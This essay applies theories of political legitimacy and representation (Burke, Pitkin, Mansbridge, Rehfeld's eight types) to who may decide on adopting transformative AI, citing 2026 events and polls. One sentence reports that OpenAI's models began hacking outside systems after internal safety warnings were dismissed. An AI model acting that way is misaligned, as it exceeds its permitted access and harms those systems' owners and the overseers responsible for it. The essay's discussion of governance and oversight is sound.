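# Who May Legitimately Decide on Transformative AI for a Whole Population

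## What is decided, who decides it now, and what legitimacy requires

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change an economy and a society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A small group of company executives, ministers and officials now decides whether whole populations will live with it, and on what terms. Whether this small group has the right to decide for everyone else is a question of legitimacy, which political philosophers have long studied. A related field, the theory of representation, studies how one person can act for many.

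The term "transformative AI" came from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on the AI's effect rather than on any particular skill, so a system that could pass every professional exam but left the economy roughly as it was would not count. Readers repeatedly took the term to mean something milder, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" was already a common phrase for a much smaller change. To correct them, Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much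 larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death and both world wars.

In July 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and economists, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement warning that AI may become radically more powerful within a decade. They wrote that the resulting transformation could exceed the Industrial Revolution and take far less time (Landemore, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*). They could be wrong, but the choices that commit a population are made before the effects appear, so it would be too late to wait for the effects before asking who may choose.

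### The five adoption decisions

An adoption decision is a choice that commits a population to living with transformative AI. There are at least five kinds of adoption decision, and different people make them.

The executives of the few companies at the frontier decide whether to build more capable models, and how fast. On 30 November 2026, for instance, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Executives also decide when to release finished products to the public. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, unveiled products meant to make AI more persistent and independent in everyday life at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day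 of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

Legislatures, and the agencies to which they delegate rule-making powers, are responsible for permitting or banning uses of AI by law, but others sometimes act first. On the day of OpenAI's conference, President Trump got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes it as a one-page pact that makes self-regulation Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures and mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely.

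Ministers and heads of agencies decide on AI in public services. The Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates unveiled FedAI, an AI platform for government, on 25 November 2026 (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). The aim is for AI to transform half of government operations within two years (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). In the United States, a president can do something similar by executive order. One such order requires agencies to integrate many of their services with a new AI-powered website (Robles, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*, 2026).

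Local councils and planning boards usually decide whether to host data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, though national leaders take sides. Trump backed building more data centres at the end of September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

Some of these decisions matter more than others. A council that refuses a data centre changes where a model runs, but seldom whether it exists. A parliament can outlaw a use of AI, but companies in other countries will still know how to build the system behind it. So the unelected executives who build and release the models largely set the options available to everyone else.

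### Why most people cannot weigh in

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, noticed that the July statement's signatories call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, but mention society only once, as a beneficiary. She sees this as a habit of mind among people who write about AI, and it may well be one. But there are also practical obstacles to consulting the public, and some would remain even if every executive and minister wanted its opinion.

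One obstacle is the number of people involved. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to company figures cited by Landemore. A billion people cannot hold a discussion, and a single vote in a national election has almost no effect on the result, let alone on one issue among dozens. Landemore replies that companies that can reach a billion people could also ask them questions. If that is right, large numbers are much more of a barrier to deliberating together than to stating a view.

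The speed of AI progress is a harder problem. ABC News reports that researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in Tolkien who needs a full day to say hello. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at leading AI companies. That is the length of an American presidential term, so a voter who chooses a candidate for their sensible view of AI may find that view outdated before the term ends.

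The public also has difficulty seeing what is going on. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) separates two sources of opacity: models rest on statistical inference that laypeople, and often experts, cannot follow, and companies deliberately withhold data and internal details as trade secrets. Abiri treats the effects as similar, since either way people cannot find out the reasons for what happens to them. The remedies differ, though. Nobody can make the statistics simple, but citizens do not need to understand them to have a sound opinion about what a model should be for, or whether a benefits office should use one. Companies could choose to disclose what they keep secret, which can include the facts such an opinion depends on. Basu recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside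 systems. Voluntary disclosure can also come late. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei announced the delay to training due to start in November, which he published on the last day of that month.

Finally, some of the people affected cannot vote. They include children, people not yet born, and foreigners, who are the largest group alive today. ChatGPT's billion users are roughly three times the population of the United States, so most of them live under other governments and have no vote for or against the one whose laws bind OpenAI. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Taken literally, it implies that no existing electorate is the right one to decide on frontier models.

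### Legitimacy as a right to decide

Legitimacy, in the normative sense, is the right to make a decision that binds others. The sociologist Max Weber used the word descriptively, calling a regime legitimate when its members believe in its authority, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the legality of its rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes both senses. To avoid confusion, Weber's sense is better called perceived legitimacy. A government that controls every newspaper may have a lot of perceived legitimacy without having the right to rule.

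Perceived legitimacy still matters. Abiri, who writes about it almost exclusively, draws on research showing that people comply with authorities because they consider the authorities and their procedures proper, not only because the results suit them. Perceived legitimacy also has some bearing on the right itself. The political theorist David Beetham held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of those subject to it, which is a stricter condition than their believing it is legitimate. On his view, a population could therefore be wrong, by its own standards, about whether its rulers are legitimate.

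Most contemporary philosophers think legitimacy applies to more than states, according to the encyclopedia, and Abiri argues that AI companies hold public authority in fact, without having acquired it in the usual ways. Philosophers originally developed the idea for states, which issue commands and enforce them. A company that releases a model commands nobody, and anyone who dislikes the product can leave it alone. This is a fair objection to applying the idea to companies where users are concerned, but it is much weaker for a translator whose trade disappears because other people use the product, or a pupil whose school adopts it. An adoption decision binds people in a looser sense than a command does, because it changes the conditions under which they live and they cannot individually opt out.

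Three other properties are easy to mistake for legitimacy, and legality is the closest to it. South Africa's parliament passed the apartheid statutes lawfully, but it had no right to impose them, because most of the people they bound could not vote in its elections. In AI, the gap between legality and legitimacy is usually less dramatic. Legislatures have not written laws for much of what AI companies do, so releasing a system can be lawful simply because no law covers it.

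Popularity is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy. An elected parliament may rightfully pass a tax that nearly everyone hates. A billion people's use of ChatGPT shows that they find it useful, but not that they have appointed OpenAI to decide anything on behalf of people who never signed up. Similarly, according to Abiri, social media platforms gave people vastly wider access to an audience, but the public kept asking why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech.

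Correctness is the last proposed requirement for legitimacy, and the most contested. If a six-week delay were exactly the right length, Amodei would have judged well, but it would still be an open question whether he had the right to set the pace of AI. A legislature that passes a foolish AI law by proper procedure has made a mistake but keeps its right to legislate. John Rawls similarly distinguished legitimacy from justice, holding that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust.

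Some philosophers reject this last separation. For Joseph Raz, an authority is justified when people do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. On that view, an authority's right to govern comes largely from being right more often than the people it governs. The usual reply is that this confuses knowledge with authority, since a doctor's knowledge of medicine gives her no power to order a stranger into surgery. The philosopher Fabienne Peter adds the more practical objection that knowledge often does not settle political decisions. For example, Amodei and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, both know the subject far better than most voters do, yet they differed on the White House accord. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the job as done.

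### Three tests: input, procedure and output

Political scientists usually divide legitimacy into parts, following Fritz Scharpf's work on the European Union. Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on citizens' participation and representation, from output legitimacy, which depends on how well policies solve problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is efficient, transparent, accountable and open to organized groups of citizens. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019) calls input legitimacy political, throughput legitimacy procedural and output legitimacy performance-based. A decision to adopt transformative AI can therefore be judged by who authorized the decider, how the decision was made and how good the result is.

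On input, American voters elected Trump, but nobody outside the companies chose the executives involved in the accord. On procedure, a voluntary pact is quick because it needs no bill, committee or vote in Congress, but this also gives outsiders little chance to object. The output depends on whether the companies keep their word, which nobody could know when the accord was signed.

Each test has defenders who consider it the decisive one. The oldest version of the input test is consent. John Locke held that no one can come under another's political power without agreeing to it, and David Hume objected that real states almost always began in violence, without anyone's consent. Requiring everyone's consent would be even less practical for AI, because any one person could block a decision. Immanuel Kant asked instead whether everyone *could* have consented to a law. That makes the test usable,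 but critics such as John Simmons say it then shows only that a law is justifiable, not that anyone has authorized it.

Pure proceduralists hold that a fair democratic process makes any result legitimate. They argue that people disagree too deeply about which outcomes are good to judge legitimacy by outcomes. David Estlund objects that flipping a coin is also fair. Proceduralists such as Thomas Christiano answer that democracy is fair in a way that a coin flip is not, because it publicly treats people as equals.

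Instrumentalists judge legitimacy only by results. Many are democrats, and they can cite Amartya Sen's finding that democracies prevent famines. Their view becomes uncomfortable for democrats in an emergency, because it raises the question of whether someone may bypass the democratic process when it is failing to act, the threat to life is enormous, and the evidence about what to do is solid. The encyclopedia notes that Ross Mittiga and Peter have both pressed this question about climate change and pandemics. Much of the argument for letting a few experts decide on AI relies on the claim that AI is such an emergency, and the requirement for solid evidence looks like the hardest to meet.

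Output is also a weak test of adoption decisions in particular, because the results are known only after the decision. A government can repeal a bad tax a few years later, and voters can judge the whole episode. A society can't reverse a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and try again. People who want to know in advance whether a decider has the right to proceed can examine the authorization and the procedure, but they have to take the output on trust.

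Scharpf thought legitimacy required both input and output, but concluded that the EU had to rely mainly on output because Europeans did not form a single people with a shared identity. His reasoning also applies to frontier AI, whose users are nothing like a single people. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) calls this lack a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to settle the principles by which AI behaves. The paper examines Anthropic's constitution, a long public document that explains how Claude should think and act. It praises the document's transparency about the company's intentions but denies that this amounts to democratic authorization. In Schmidt's terms, Anthropic's strength on procedure does not make up for its weakness on input. Schmidt is more hopeful about the EU, where she thinks improvements on one test can reinforce the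 others, but her case assumes that elected governments in the member states supply the input.

### Authorization and accountability

The terms for the input test and part of the procedural test come from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), still the usual starting point for the subject. Pitkin distinguished several views of representation. The most formal view concerns only the arrangements around the representative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* divides into authorization and accountability.

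Authorization is the act or procedure by which someone gains the right to decide for others, such as an election, an appointment or a draw by lot. It does not depend on how well the person then behaves. A president who won a fair election has authorization to decide on AI even if every such decision is poor and hardly any voters had AI in mind. Authorization comes from a particular constituency, the people on whose behalf the representative decides, so American voters can authorize a president to act for Americans but not for Kenyans.

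Accountability means being answerable to the people one decided for, and Jane Mansbridge showed that the word covers two different things. A representative may *give an account* by explaining what she did and why, or she may be subject to *sanctions*, which are rewards and penalties, chiefly the loss of office. Mansbridge's example of one-way account-giving is the opinions of the US Supreme Court, in which the justices explain themselves at length to a public that cannot vote them out. She contrasts this with a two-way form, in which representatives and constituents question each other and find out whether they still agree.

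Like the court opinions, Amodei's announcement gives reasons for a decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) spends more than 4,000 words arguing for the delay and explaining why Anthropic would not stop altogether, which is more explanation than many ministers give. Readers who found the argument weak had no way to penalise its author, but investors did. Anthropic's shares, which had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane count such pressure from investors and consumers as one of seven forms of accountability, along with legal penalties and damage to reputation. This pressure does constrain a company, but it makes the company answer to shareholders, whose interests only sometimes match those of the wider population.

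Mark Bovens sets a stricter standard, under which accountability requires information, debate and judgment: someone outside must learn what happened and be able to question it and impose consequences. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) turns this into a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing, with failing reserved for arrangements that lack at least one of the three entirely. The White House accord provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, which should produce some information. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no legal force. It might rate as strained if damage to reputation counts as a consequence, though that would be a generous reading. Trump is the only participant whom voters authorized, but he is hardly more accountable to them than the others are, because the Constitution bars him from being elected a third time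 and voters can now punish only his party.

How much sanctions should matter is disputed. Mansbridge thinks that they often fail and that voters may do better to choose representatives who already share their aims. The three main models of a representative (the delegate, the trustee and the gyroscopic representative) differ partly on this question. Decisions to adopt transformative AI give those who doubt sanctions another argument. A sanction comes after a decision, and it works by improving the next one or by deterring the decider beforehand. If a decision on transformative AI turns out badly and nobody can reverse it, voters will still have to live with the result after they remove the person responsible.

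## Delegates, trustees and gyroscopic representatives

A legislator who disagrees with her voters about AI must decide whether to vote their way or her own. Writers on representation long described this choice with two models. A delegate does what the constituency wants, while a trustee does what he or she judges best for the whole population, even against its expressed wishes. Mansbridge has since added the gyroscopic representative, whom voters choose for her existing convictions and who then acts on those convictions with little regard to sanctions.

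### Burke at Bristol

The classic statement of the trustee's position is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, although it never uses the word "trustee". Burke gave the speech on 3 November 1774, when the sheriffs declared him and Henry Cruger the city's two members of Parliament. Cruger, who spoke first, supported "instructions", meaning orders from constituents that their member would have to obey. Burke explained why he would not take any.

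Burke first conceded that a representative should stay in close contact with his constituents, give great weight to their wishes and always put their interest before his own. But he argued that a representative should not give up his judgment to them, because he did not get it from them. Burke called his judgment and conscience "a trust from Providence", for the abuse of which he was "deeply answerable". This is the closest he came to the later term "trustee", which fits his meaning poorly. A legal trustee holds property for a beneficiary and answers to the beneficiary for it. Burke's trust came from God, and he seems to have meant that he would answer to God for misusing it.

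One of Burke's arguments was that government is a matter of reason, and that members find the best reasons by debating. If government were only a matter of will, he said, the voters' will should prevail over his without question. When constituents instruct a member, they decide the conclusion before the debate starts, and they may live three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. This argument is stronger when the member learns something in the debate that constituents cannot. In 1774 he usually did, because news from London travelled by horse. Constituents can now watch a committee hearing on an AI bill live, so the argument has to rest more on who has the time to watch it.

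The other argument concerned whose good a member should serve. Burke saw Parliament as the assembly of one nation with one interest, not a "congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests". He told the voters that, once chosen, their representative was a member of Parliament rather than the member for Bristol. If the city formed a hasty opinion that went against the good of everyone else, he argued, its member should be no more willing than any other to put it into effect.

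These arguments are independent. A member could use his own judgment to get as much as possible for Bristol, or he could try to serve the whole nation by trusting his voters' view of what was good for it.

Burke acted on his view, most famously by supporting freer trade with Ireland. By 1780 he had annoyed Bristol's voters so much that he could not win, and he withdrew from the poll. His patron, Lord Rockingham, then gave him a safe seat, which he kept until he retired in 1794. Before Bristol, he had sat for Wendover, where the voters were Lord Verney's tenants and voted as he wanted. Burke could defy his constituents more easily because he had patrons who could find him another seat.

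### The instructed delegate

Burke also rejected the idea that a representative must obey his constituents' mandates "blindly and implicitly", and even argue for them, against his own clearest convictions. He said such mandates were unknown to British law. Fifteen years later, the United States House of Representatives considered adding something similar to the Constitution. On 15 August 1789, during debate on the text that became the First Amendment, Thomas Tucker of South Carolina moved to add a right of the people "to instruct their Representatives". Tucker pointed out that Virginia and North Carolina had both recommended such a right, according to Teaching American History's *Debates over the Bill of Rights in the First Congress*. The House rejected the motion.

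*Debate in House of Representatives* records a strong case for the delegate. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts argued that if the people are sovereign, it is absurd to deny that they may instruct and control those who act for them. John Page of Virginia asked what use it was for citizens to consult about the common good if they could not then tell their representatives what to do. Gerry also hoped that members would never presume that all the country's wisdom was in the House, and thought that instructions would bring in knowledge from people who had no wish to stand for office.

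Roger Sherman of Connecticut made Burke's objection in a more practical form. If instructions decided everything, a member would only have to lay his on the table. Thomas Hartley of Pennsylvania feared that members with conflicting instructions might be unable to pass anything, since there might be no point on which a majority had been told to agree. James Madison then raised a harder case. He asked whether a member must vote for a measure his constituents demand if he knows something they do not, and it convinces him that the measure will endanger the public. He also asked what happens if the member refuses. If his vote still counts, it is hard to see what the right to instruct him would achieve.

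Gerry gave up part of the delegate's claim. He thought the people had a right to bind their representatives, but that Tucker's words would not do so. A member could still act as he pleased, and voters could refuse to re-elect him. Michael Stone of Maryland read the same words as binding, and predicted that judges would have to collect instructions from all over the Union to find out which laws were valid. Jeremiah Wadsworth of Connecticut doubted that voters would punish disobedience. He had seen people re-elect representatives who disobeyed their instructions, and despise those who obeyed against their own convictions.

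A strict delegate is legally bound to follow the constituency's instructions, while a looser delegate is free to disobey but follows the constituency's wishes anyway, from a sense of duty or fear of losing office. Almost all delegates in legislatures are now of the looser kind. *Modes of Political Representation* (Andeweg and Thomassen, 2005) reports that the Netherlands and most other Western democracies abolished legally binding mandates long ago.

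Legislators are often reluctant to choose between the two models. The Netherlands has no electoral districts, so interviewers for the Dutch Parliamentary Studies asked members of parliament whether they should follow their party's voters or their own judgment. Between 1972 and 2001, the share who chose their own judgment fell from 71 to 40 per cent, while the share who chose the voters rose from 7 to 21 per cent. By 2001, another 40 per cent answered that it depends. Some members called the question silly or almost unanswerable. The political scientists Philip Converse and Roy Pierce had already doubted that many legislators would fall outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the district completely and 1 means following it at every step.

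"Delegate" and "trustee" describe whole careers poorly. They are more useful for describing a single decision, because a legislator who spends her career between the two roles still has to vote yes or no on an AI bill.

Voters find the choice easier than politicians do, and they tend to prefer delegates. In a 2003 survey that Andeweg and Thomassen report, 76 per cent of Dutch voters thought translating citizens' views into policy mattered more than winning support for a party's views. Only 33 per cent of members of parliament agreed when asked the same question in 2001.

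### Promises, expectations and convictions

Delegates and trustees differ in how they act in office. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, paid more attention to how voters influence those actions. She called the traditional arrangement *promissory* representation, in which candidates make promises during the campaign and voters later judge whether they kept them. These promises give the voters at the last election power over a representative for the rest of her term. If she promised to oppose automated benefit decisions and then votes for them, she has broken her word, whatever she has learned since.

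This works best when voters have stable preferences and the agenda is predictable, two conditions that Andeweg and Thomassen list among the demanding assumptions behind this kind of control. AI policy often fails to meet the second, since the technology can change a great deal within one term.

In *anticipatory* representation, the representative looks ahead to the next election and does what she thinks voters will approve of by then. Those future voters have power over her through her guess about what they will think. She may therefore support something that most of her district dislikes today if she expects it to be working well by polling day. She also has a reason to try to change voters' minds before then, honestly or dishonestly.

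A voter has one vote with which to judge both promises and results, and the two can conflict, as when a party has a good record and an alarming programme. When the 2003 Dutch survey asked voters which function of elections mattered more, 70 per cent chose hearing politicians' plans and 30 per cent chose holding them to account for the past. Anticipatory representation also depends on a threat that voters may not carry out. Matsusaka (2025) describes this as a known flaw in theories that rely on the threat, because voters with every reason to punish a bad incumbent may not do so if the challenger is even worse.

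A *gyroscopic* representative, by contrast, acts on her own principles and her own idea of common sense, like a gyroscope that keeps its direction. In the pure case, voters have no power over her, although Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, adds that no case is pure. Voters instead change how the whole legislature behaves by electing someone who already leans a certain way. Mansbridge describes this as relying on the representative's own motivation rather than the threat of punishment. If voters have understood the candidate correctly, they don't need to supervise her after electing her.

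Mansbridge also described surrogate representation, in which legislators act for people outside their own districts. She accepted that none of the newer forms meets the standard of accountability that suits representation based on promises. She argued that each needs its own standards, which apply more to the political system as a whole than to individual representatives and their voters.

Gyroscopic representatives resemble Burke's trustees, but Mansbridge distinguishes the two. She objects to the hierarchy that the word "trustee" implies. People sometimes set up a financial trust because they think the beneficiary should never control the money, and a political trustee likewise claims to know better than the people what is good for them. Gyroscopic representatives need not claim this superiority. Voters often look for someone "just like" themselves, and candidates, unlike Burke, often present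 themselves that way. Gyroscopic representatives also need not care about the whole nation, since voters could elect one who would only ever support benefits for their own group. Mansbridge therefore classes the trustee as the least democratic kind of gyroscopic representative.

### Rehfeld's eight types

The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld thought that the old pair needed to be taken apart more thoroughly. In *Representation Rethought* (2009), he argued that "delegate" and "trustee" each combine answers to three different questions:

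- **Aims:** does the representative seek the good of everyone, or of a part, such as her own district?
- **Judgment:** does she rely on her own view of what would achieve that good, or on someone else's?
- **Responsiveness:** how much does the prospect of reward or punishment change what she does?

A traditional trustee aims at the good of all, relies on her own judgment and is largely unmoved by sanctions. A traditional delegate is the opposite in every respect. But these traits can be combined in other ways. In 1959, Heinz Eulau and his colleagues, who studied American state legislators with Burke's theory in mind, had already separated whose good a representative serves from whose judgment she uses. Adding responsiveness to sanctions as a third distinction gives eight types.

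| Rehfeld's type | Whose good she aims at | Whose judgment she uses | Response to sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkean trustee | Everyone's | Her own | Weaker |
| Madisonian lawmaker | Everyone's | Her own | Stronger |
| Civil servant | Everyone's | Someone else's | Weaker |
| Anti-Federalist | Everyone's | Someone else's | Stronger |
| Volunteer | A part's | Her own | Weaker |
| Professional | A part's | Her own | Stronger |
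| Ambassador | A part's | Someone else's | Weaker |
| Pared-down delegate | A part's | Someone else's | Stronger |

Several of the names come from outside legislatures, since the same questions arise for anyone who decides on behalf of others. An ambassador pursues her own country's interest on instructions from home. A professional, such as a lawyer, uses her own judgment for a client who can dismiss her. The Anti-Federalists opposed the US Constitution, and many of them wanted frequent elections and representatives who stayed close to the people.

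The last column shows whether the threat of a sanction changes the representative's conduct, not whether voters can carry out the threat. Bristol's voters could remove Burke, and in effect they did, but the prospect of removal had not changed how he acted, so he belongs in the top row.

Judgment and responsiveness are also hard to tell apart from outside. Two legislators may have identical voting records, though one follows her district because she thinks its people know best and the other because she is afraid they will vote her out. If both announced their retirement, the first would carry on as before, while the second could start voting as she liked.

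Rehfeld separated the question of who has the final say from the question of whether a representative uses her own judgment or follows her voters' views. Voters can instruct a representative to act as a trustee. If a district elects a legislator on the express condition that she study AI bills and vote as she thinks best, she is still following its instructions when she ignores its opinion polls. A legislator with full authority to decide for herself may also choose to do whatever the polls favour.

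Burke gave his speech after the sheriffs had declared the result, so Bristol's voters could not have approved of it by electing him. He based his independence on Providence and the nature of Parliament, and never claimed that the voters had granted it.

Legitimacy depends more on authority than on anything in the table. The head of an AI company could fit the description of a Burkean trustee perfectly even if no one had given her the right to decide.

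### The argument over "gyroscopic"

Rehfeld borrowed Mansbridge's term "gyroscopic" but used it only to describe responsiveness. In his sense, a gyroscopic representative is one who does not respond to sanctions, whatever her aims and whoever's judgment she relies on. This definition sets fewer conditions than Mansbridge's, so it covers more types. It includes four of the eight, among them an ambassador who faithfully carries out orders from home and has no inner direction. Mansbridge's covers only the Burkean trustee and the volunteer.

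Mansbridge (2011), in *Clarifying the Concept of Representation*, answered that gyroscopic representatives are both relatively self-reliant in judgment and relatively unresponsive to sanctions. She also proposed abandoning the trustee concept in favor of a selection model, in which voters exercise control by choosing and replacing gyroscopic representatives. The model depends on voters and representatives sharing objectives even without sanctions, as she had explained in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2009).

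She also complained that Rehfeld concentrated on the characteristics of individual representatives. She wanted to study the relationship between representatives and constituents, and the wider system around them, including unelected representatives. This matters because a volunteer who tells her district exactly what she believes before it elects her belongs in the same row of Rehfeld's table as one who hides her beliefs, even though only the first one's district gets what it chose.

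Rehfeld's table is better for predicting how legislators will vote. But it leaves out how they got their seats, which is Mansbridge's main interest and has more to do with whether they have the right to decide.

### A vote on AI and welfare claims

Suppose a legislator has to vote on a bill that would let AI agents decide most welfare claims. Her district opposes it, but she thinks it would help the country. Suppose first that her constituents think the bill would be bad for both the district and the country.

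If she is a Burkean trustee, she votes for the bill. She wants what is best for the country, trusts her own view of what that is, and accepts that she may lose her seat.

Four of the types vote against it. The civil servant and the Anti-Federalist also want what is best for the country, but they rely on their constituents to judge what that is. The ambassador and the pared-down delegate want what is best for the district, and they too rely on their constituents to judge it. Wanting to be re-elected gives the Anti-Federalist and the pared-down delegate another reason to vote no. All this assumes that the four rely on their constituents' judgment rather than someone else's. A legislator who relied on her party leader, or on a panel of benefits experts, might vote the other way.

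The Madisonian lawmaker could vote either way, because the table does not show whether her judgment in favour of the bill outweighs the threat of losing her seat over it. With an election three years away and few voters paying attention, she would probably vote yes. If an opponent had made the bill the main issue of a close race, she might well vote no.

We can't tell how the volunteer would vote, because she cares about her district's good as she sees it, and the example gives only her opinion about the country's. If the district has a large claims-processing office, she may think the bill helps the country but would eliminate hundreds of her constituents' jobs, and vote no. If many of them wait months for a decision on their claims, she may think it would help them too, and vote yes against their wishes. The professional makes the same calculation with an election in mind. She has no reason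 to support the bill if she thinks it would harm the district, but if she thinks it would help, she faces the same conflict as the Madisonian lawmaker.

The votes also depend on why the district objects. Suppose its people accept that the bill would be good for the country, and oppose it only because their local benefits office would close. The civil servant now votes yes, because the people whose judgment she relies on think the country would gain. The Anti-Federalist would like to do the same but has to consider the risk of losing her seat. An ordinary opinion poll might find 60 per cent of the district opposed in either case, so a legislator who wants to defer to her constituents also needs to know their reasons.

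Timing also matters in Mansbridge's forms of representation. A promissory representative looks back to what she told voters during the campaign, but if she said nothing about AI in welfare offices, her promises do not settle the vote. An anticipatory representative tries to imagine the next election. By then, claimants may be getting their money faster, or newspapers may be reporting many cases of people the AI agents wrongly turned down. A gyroscopic representative follows her own convictions. If they concern the national good, she votes yes, and her district has less reason to complain if she campaigned as an enthusiast for AI in government.

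The types vote differently only when there is some disagreement. If the district liked the bill, and the representative and her constituents all thought it would help both the district and the country, all eight types would vote yes, and nobody could tell from the vote which type she was.

### What a representative owes when she disagrees

Rehfeld's types do not show how the legislator ought to vote. Pitkin thought neither side could win the argument between delegates and trustees, because both are right about what representation means. In a passage that Andeweg and Thomassen quote, she wrote that the represented "must be both present and not present". A legislator who only passes on orders is hardly acting at all, so she is not really acting for anyone. If she ignores her constituents, they are not acting through her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin wanted to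 preserve this paradox. She thought representatives should be free to decide according to their own understanding of their constituents' interests, and that constituents should be free to use their own preferences to judge them.

Pitkin argues that a representative should act in the interest of the people she represents and be responsive to them. Most of the time, their wishes and their interest will coincide. When she goes against their wishes, she owes them a justification. She must not be persistently at odds with them without a good reason, which has to explain why what they want is not in their interest.

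A legislator who votes for the welfare bill and tells her district that it will help the country may not have given the right kind of reason. If she represents the district, she has to explain what its people will get out of the bill, such as quicker decisions or a right to appeal to a human official. If she claims to represent the whole country, she needs to say so and explain why the voters of one district should accept that. Pitkin tied representation to people's interests as well as their wishes, so a legislator who believes the bill would make her district better off also has to defend voting no, even though the district wants her to.

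It is less clear who decides whether a justification is good enough. If constituents must accept it, they have a veto, and every representative becomes a delegate. If the representative is the only judge, Pitkin's standard adds little to what Burke offered his constituents in Bristol. The legislator can reduce this problem by giving reasons that people can check. If she tells her district that AI agents will wrongly refuse fewer benefit claims than officials do, the benefits agency can publish both error rates, and her constituents can see within a year or two whether she was right.

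## Following public opinion on AI: the delegate's case

Under Pitkin's standard, a legislator may go against her constituents' wishes as long as she can justify it to them. A delegate gives up that freedom and votes as they want. For AI, the argument that she should do so has four steps:

1. People have a right to a say over decisions that bind them.
2. They have a view on AI.
3. Their representatives can find out what that view is.
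4. So representatives should follow it.

The public's right to a say doesn't quite imply that a representative must obey public opinion. That right might amount to no more than a vote every few years for whoever will make the decisions, which Bristol's voters had under Burke. The delegate has to add that a say matters little if it cannot change the decision. Her argument for this is unusually good in the case of transformative AI, because if nobody can reverse its adoption, voters' only useful say comes before it.

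She can also ask whom she should follow instead. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI earn their living from it, and they disagree with one another. Voters seem to like the idea of deciding for themselves. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI development. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had targeted during his failed run for Congress. Billionaires were unlikely to win that comparison, and a voter who picked the public might have been just as happy with Congress.

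A right to a say also has limits, as most defenders of the delegate accept. If 60 per cent of a district wanted AI to monitor only the immigrants who live there, being a majority would not give them a right to it.

### What Americans wanted in autumn 2026

The best recent evidence of American opinion on AI comes from the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It recruits its panel by random sampling rather than taking volunteers, and neither partner campaigns on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was developing too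 quickly, as did 54 per cent of Republicans.

The same poll's questions about the government's priorities give a delegate clearer guidance on how to vote than its question about speed. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that importance to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. However, respondents rated each goal separately, so they never had to choose between them. In a Fox News poll that did make voters choose, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach to AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara, 2025).

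Other pollsters asked about superintelligence. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, covers a survey of 1,000 registered voters that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran at the end of September. The firm defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight per cent opposed letting companies build it, and 61 per cent believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

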